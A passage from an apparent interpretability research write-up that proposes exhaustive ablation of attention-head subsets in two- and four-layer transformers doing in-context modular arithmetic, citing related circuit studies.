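The fitted constants in the fifth row are needed only if the other reference values fail. Using separate constants for x, y and z tokens would mean fitting 1,920 numbers, 128 for each token type in each of five heads.

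E can score well without being the only set of heads that works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes an exhaustive search for explanations of small networks trained on Boolean functions such as XOR. As Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise the result, several different circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour without error, and the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. The experimenter should therefore list every set of heads that performs about as well as the full model but would fall short if any one head were removed. If some of these sets contain no circle head, the circles are one sufficient mechanism among several.

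The full set of results also shows which heads matter only in combination. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports this kind of analysis for ten heads of the Mary and John circuit, using mean ablation. Two name movers and the previous-token head 4.11 had almost no effect when patched alone but contributed substantially in pairs with other heads. Duplicate-token and induction heads could largely substitute for each other, while induction and S-inhibition heads worked together. If a circle head and a non-circle head worked together in this way in the arithmetic model, that would suggest that the non-circle head is part of the mechanism, even if its output looks shapeless.

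### The four-layer model

The four-layer model has 16 heads, which form 65,536 subsets. Measuring each subset on 1,000 prompts is still feasible and would probably take a few hours on one GPU, though the experimenter should remeasure any subsets with striking results on new prompts.

Sorting the heads is harder than in the two-layer model. He and colleagues found one head with a circle of circles that goes around twice before it repeats, which corresponds to k = 2 in the circle score. Two more heads have circles that depend on the prompt, and He and colleagues think these heads may together do what the second-layer circle head does in the smaller model. They say they still don't understand the role of every part of the deeper models. A fair test would put the two prompt-dependent heads in their own group and report the results twice, once with the group counted as explained and once as unexplained.

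The number of examples also matters more, because a head used for ratio matching may be essential after two examples and unnecessary after 16, when the model has shifted to modular regression. Averaging over all prompt lengths could therefore make the head look moderately useful throughout.

Prompts with some wrong answers would also be worth adding. When prompts contain many examples, the four-layer model performs well even if about 40% of the answers in them are wrong, whereas the two-layer model is easily disrupted. He et al. take this as a hint that the deeper model averages over many examples. Some heads may contribute to this robustness but make no difference on clean prompts.

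An experimenter would also need to choose the checkpoint more carefully, because some four-layer models learn to solve unseen tasks and then lose the ability as training continues. The six-layer models have 24 heads, which gives 16.8 million subsets of heads, so the experimenter would have to sample subsets and could miss a combination that matters.
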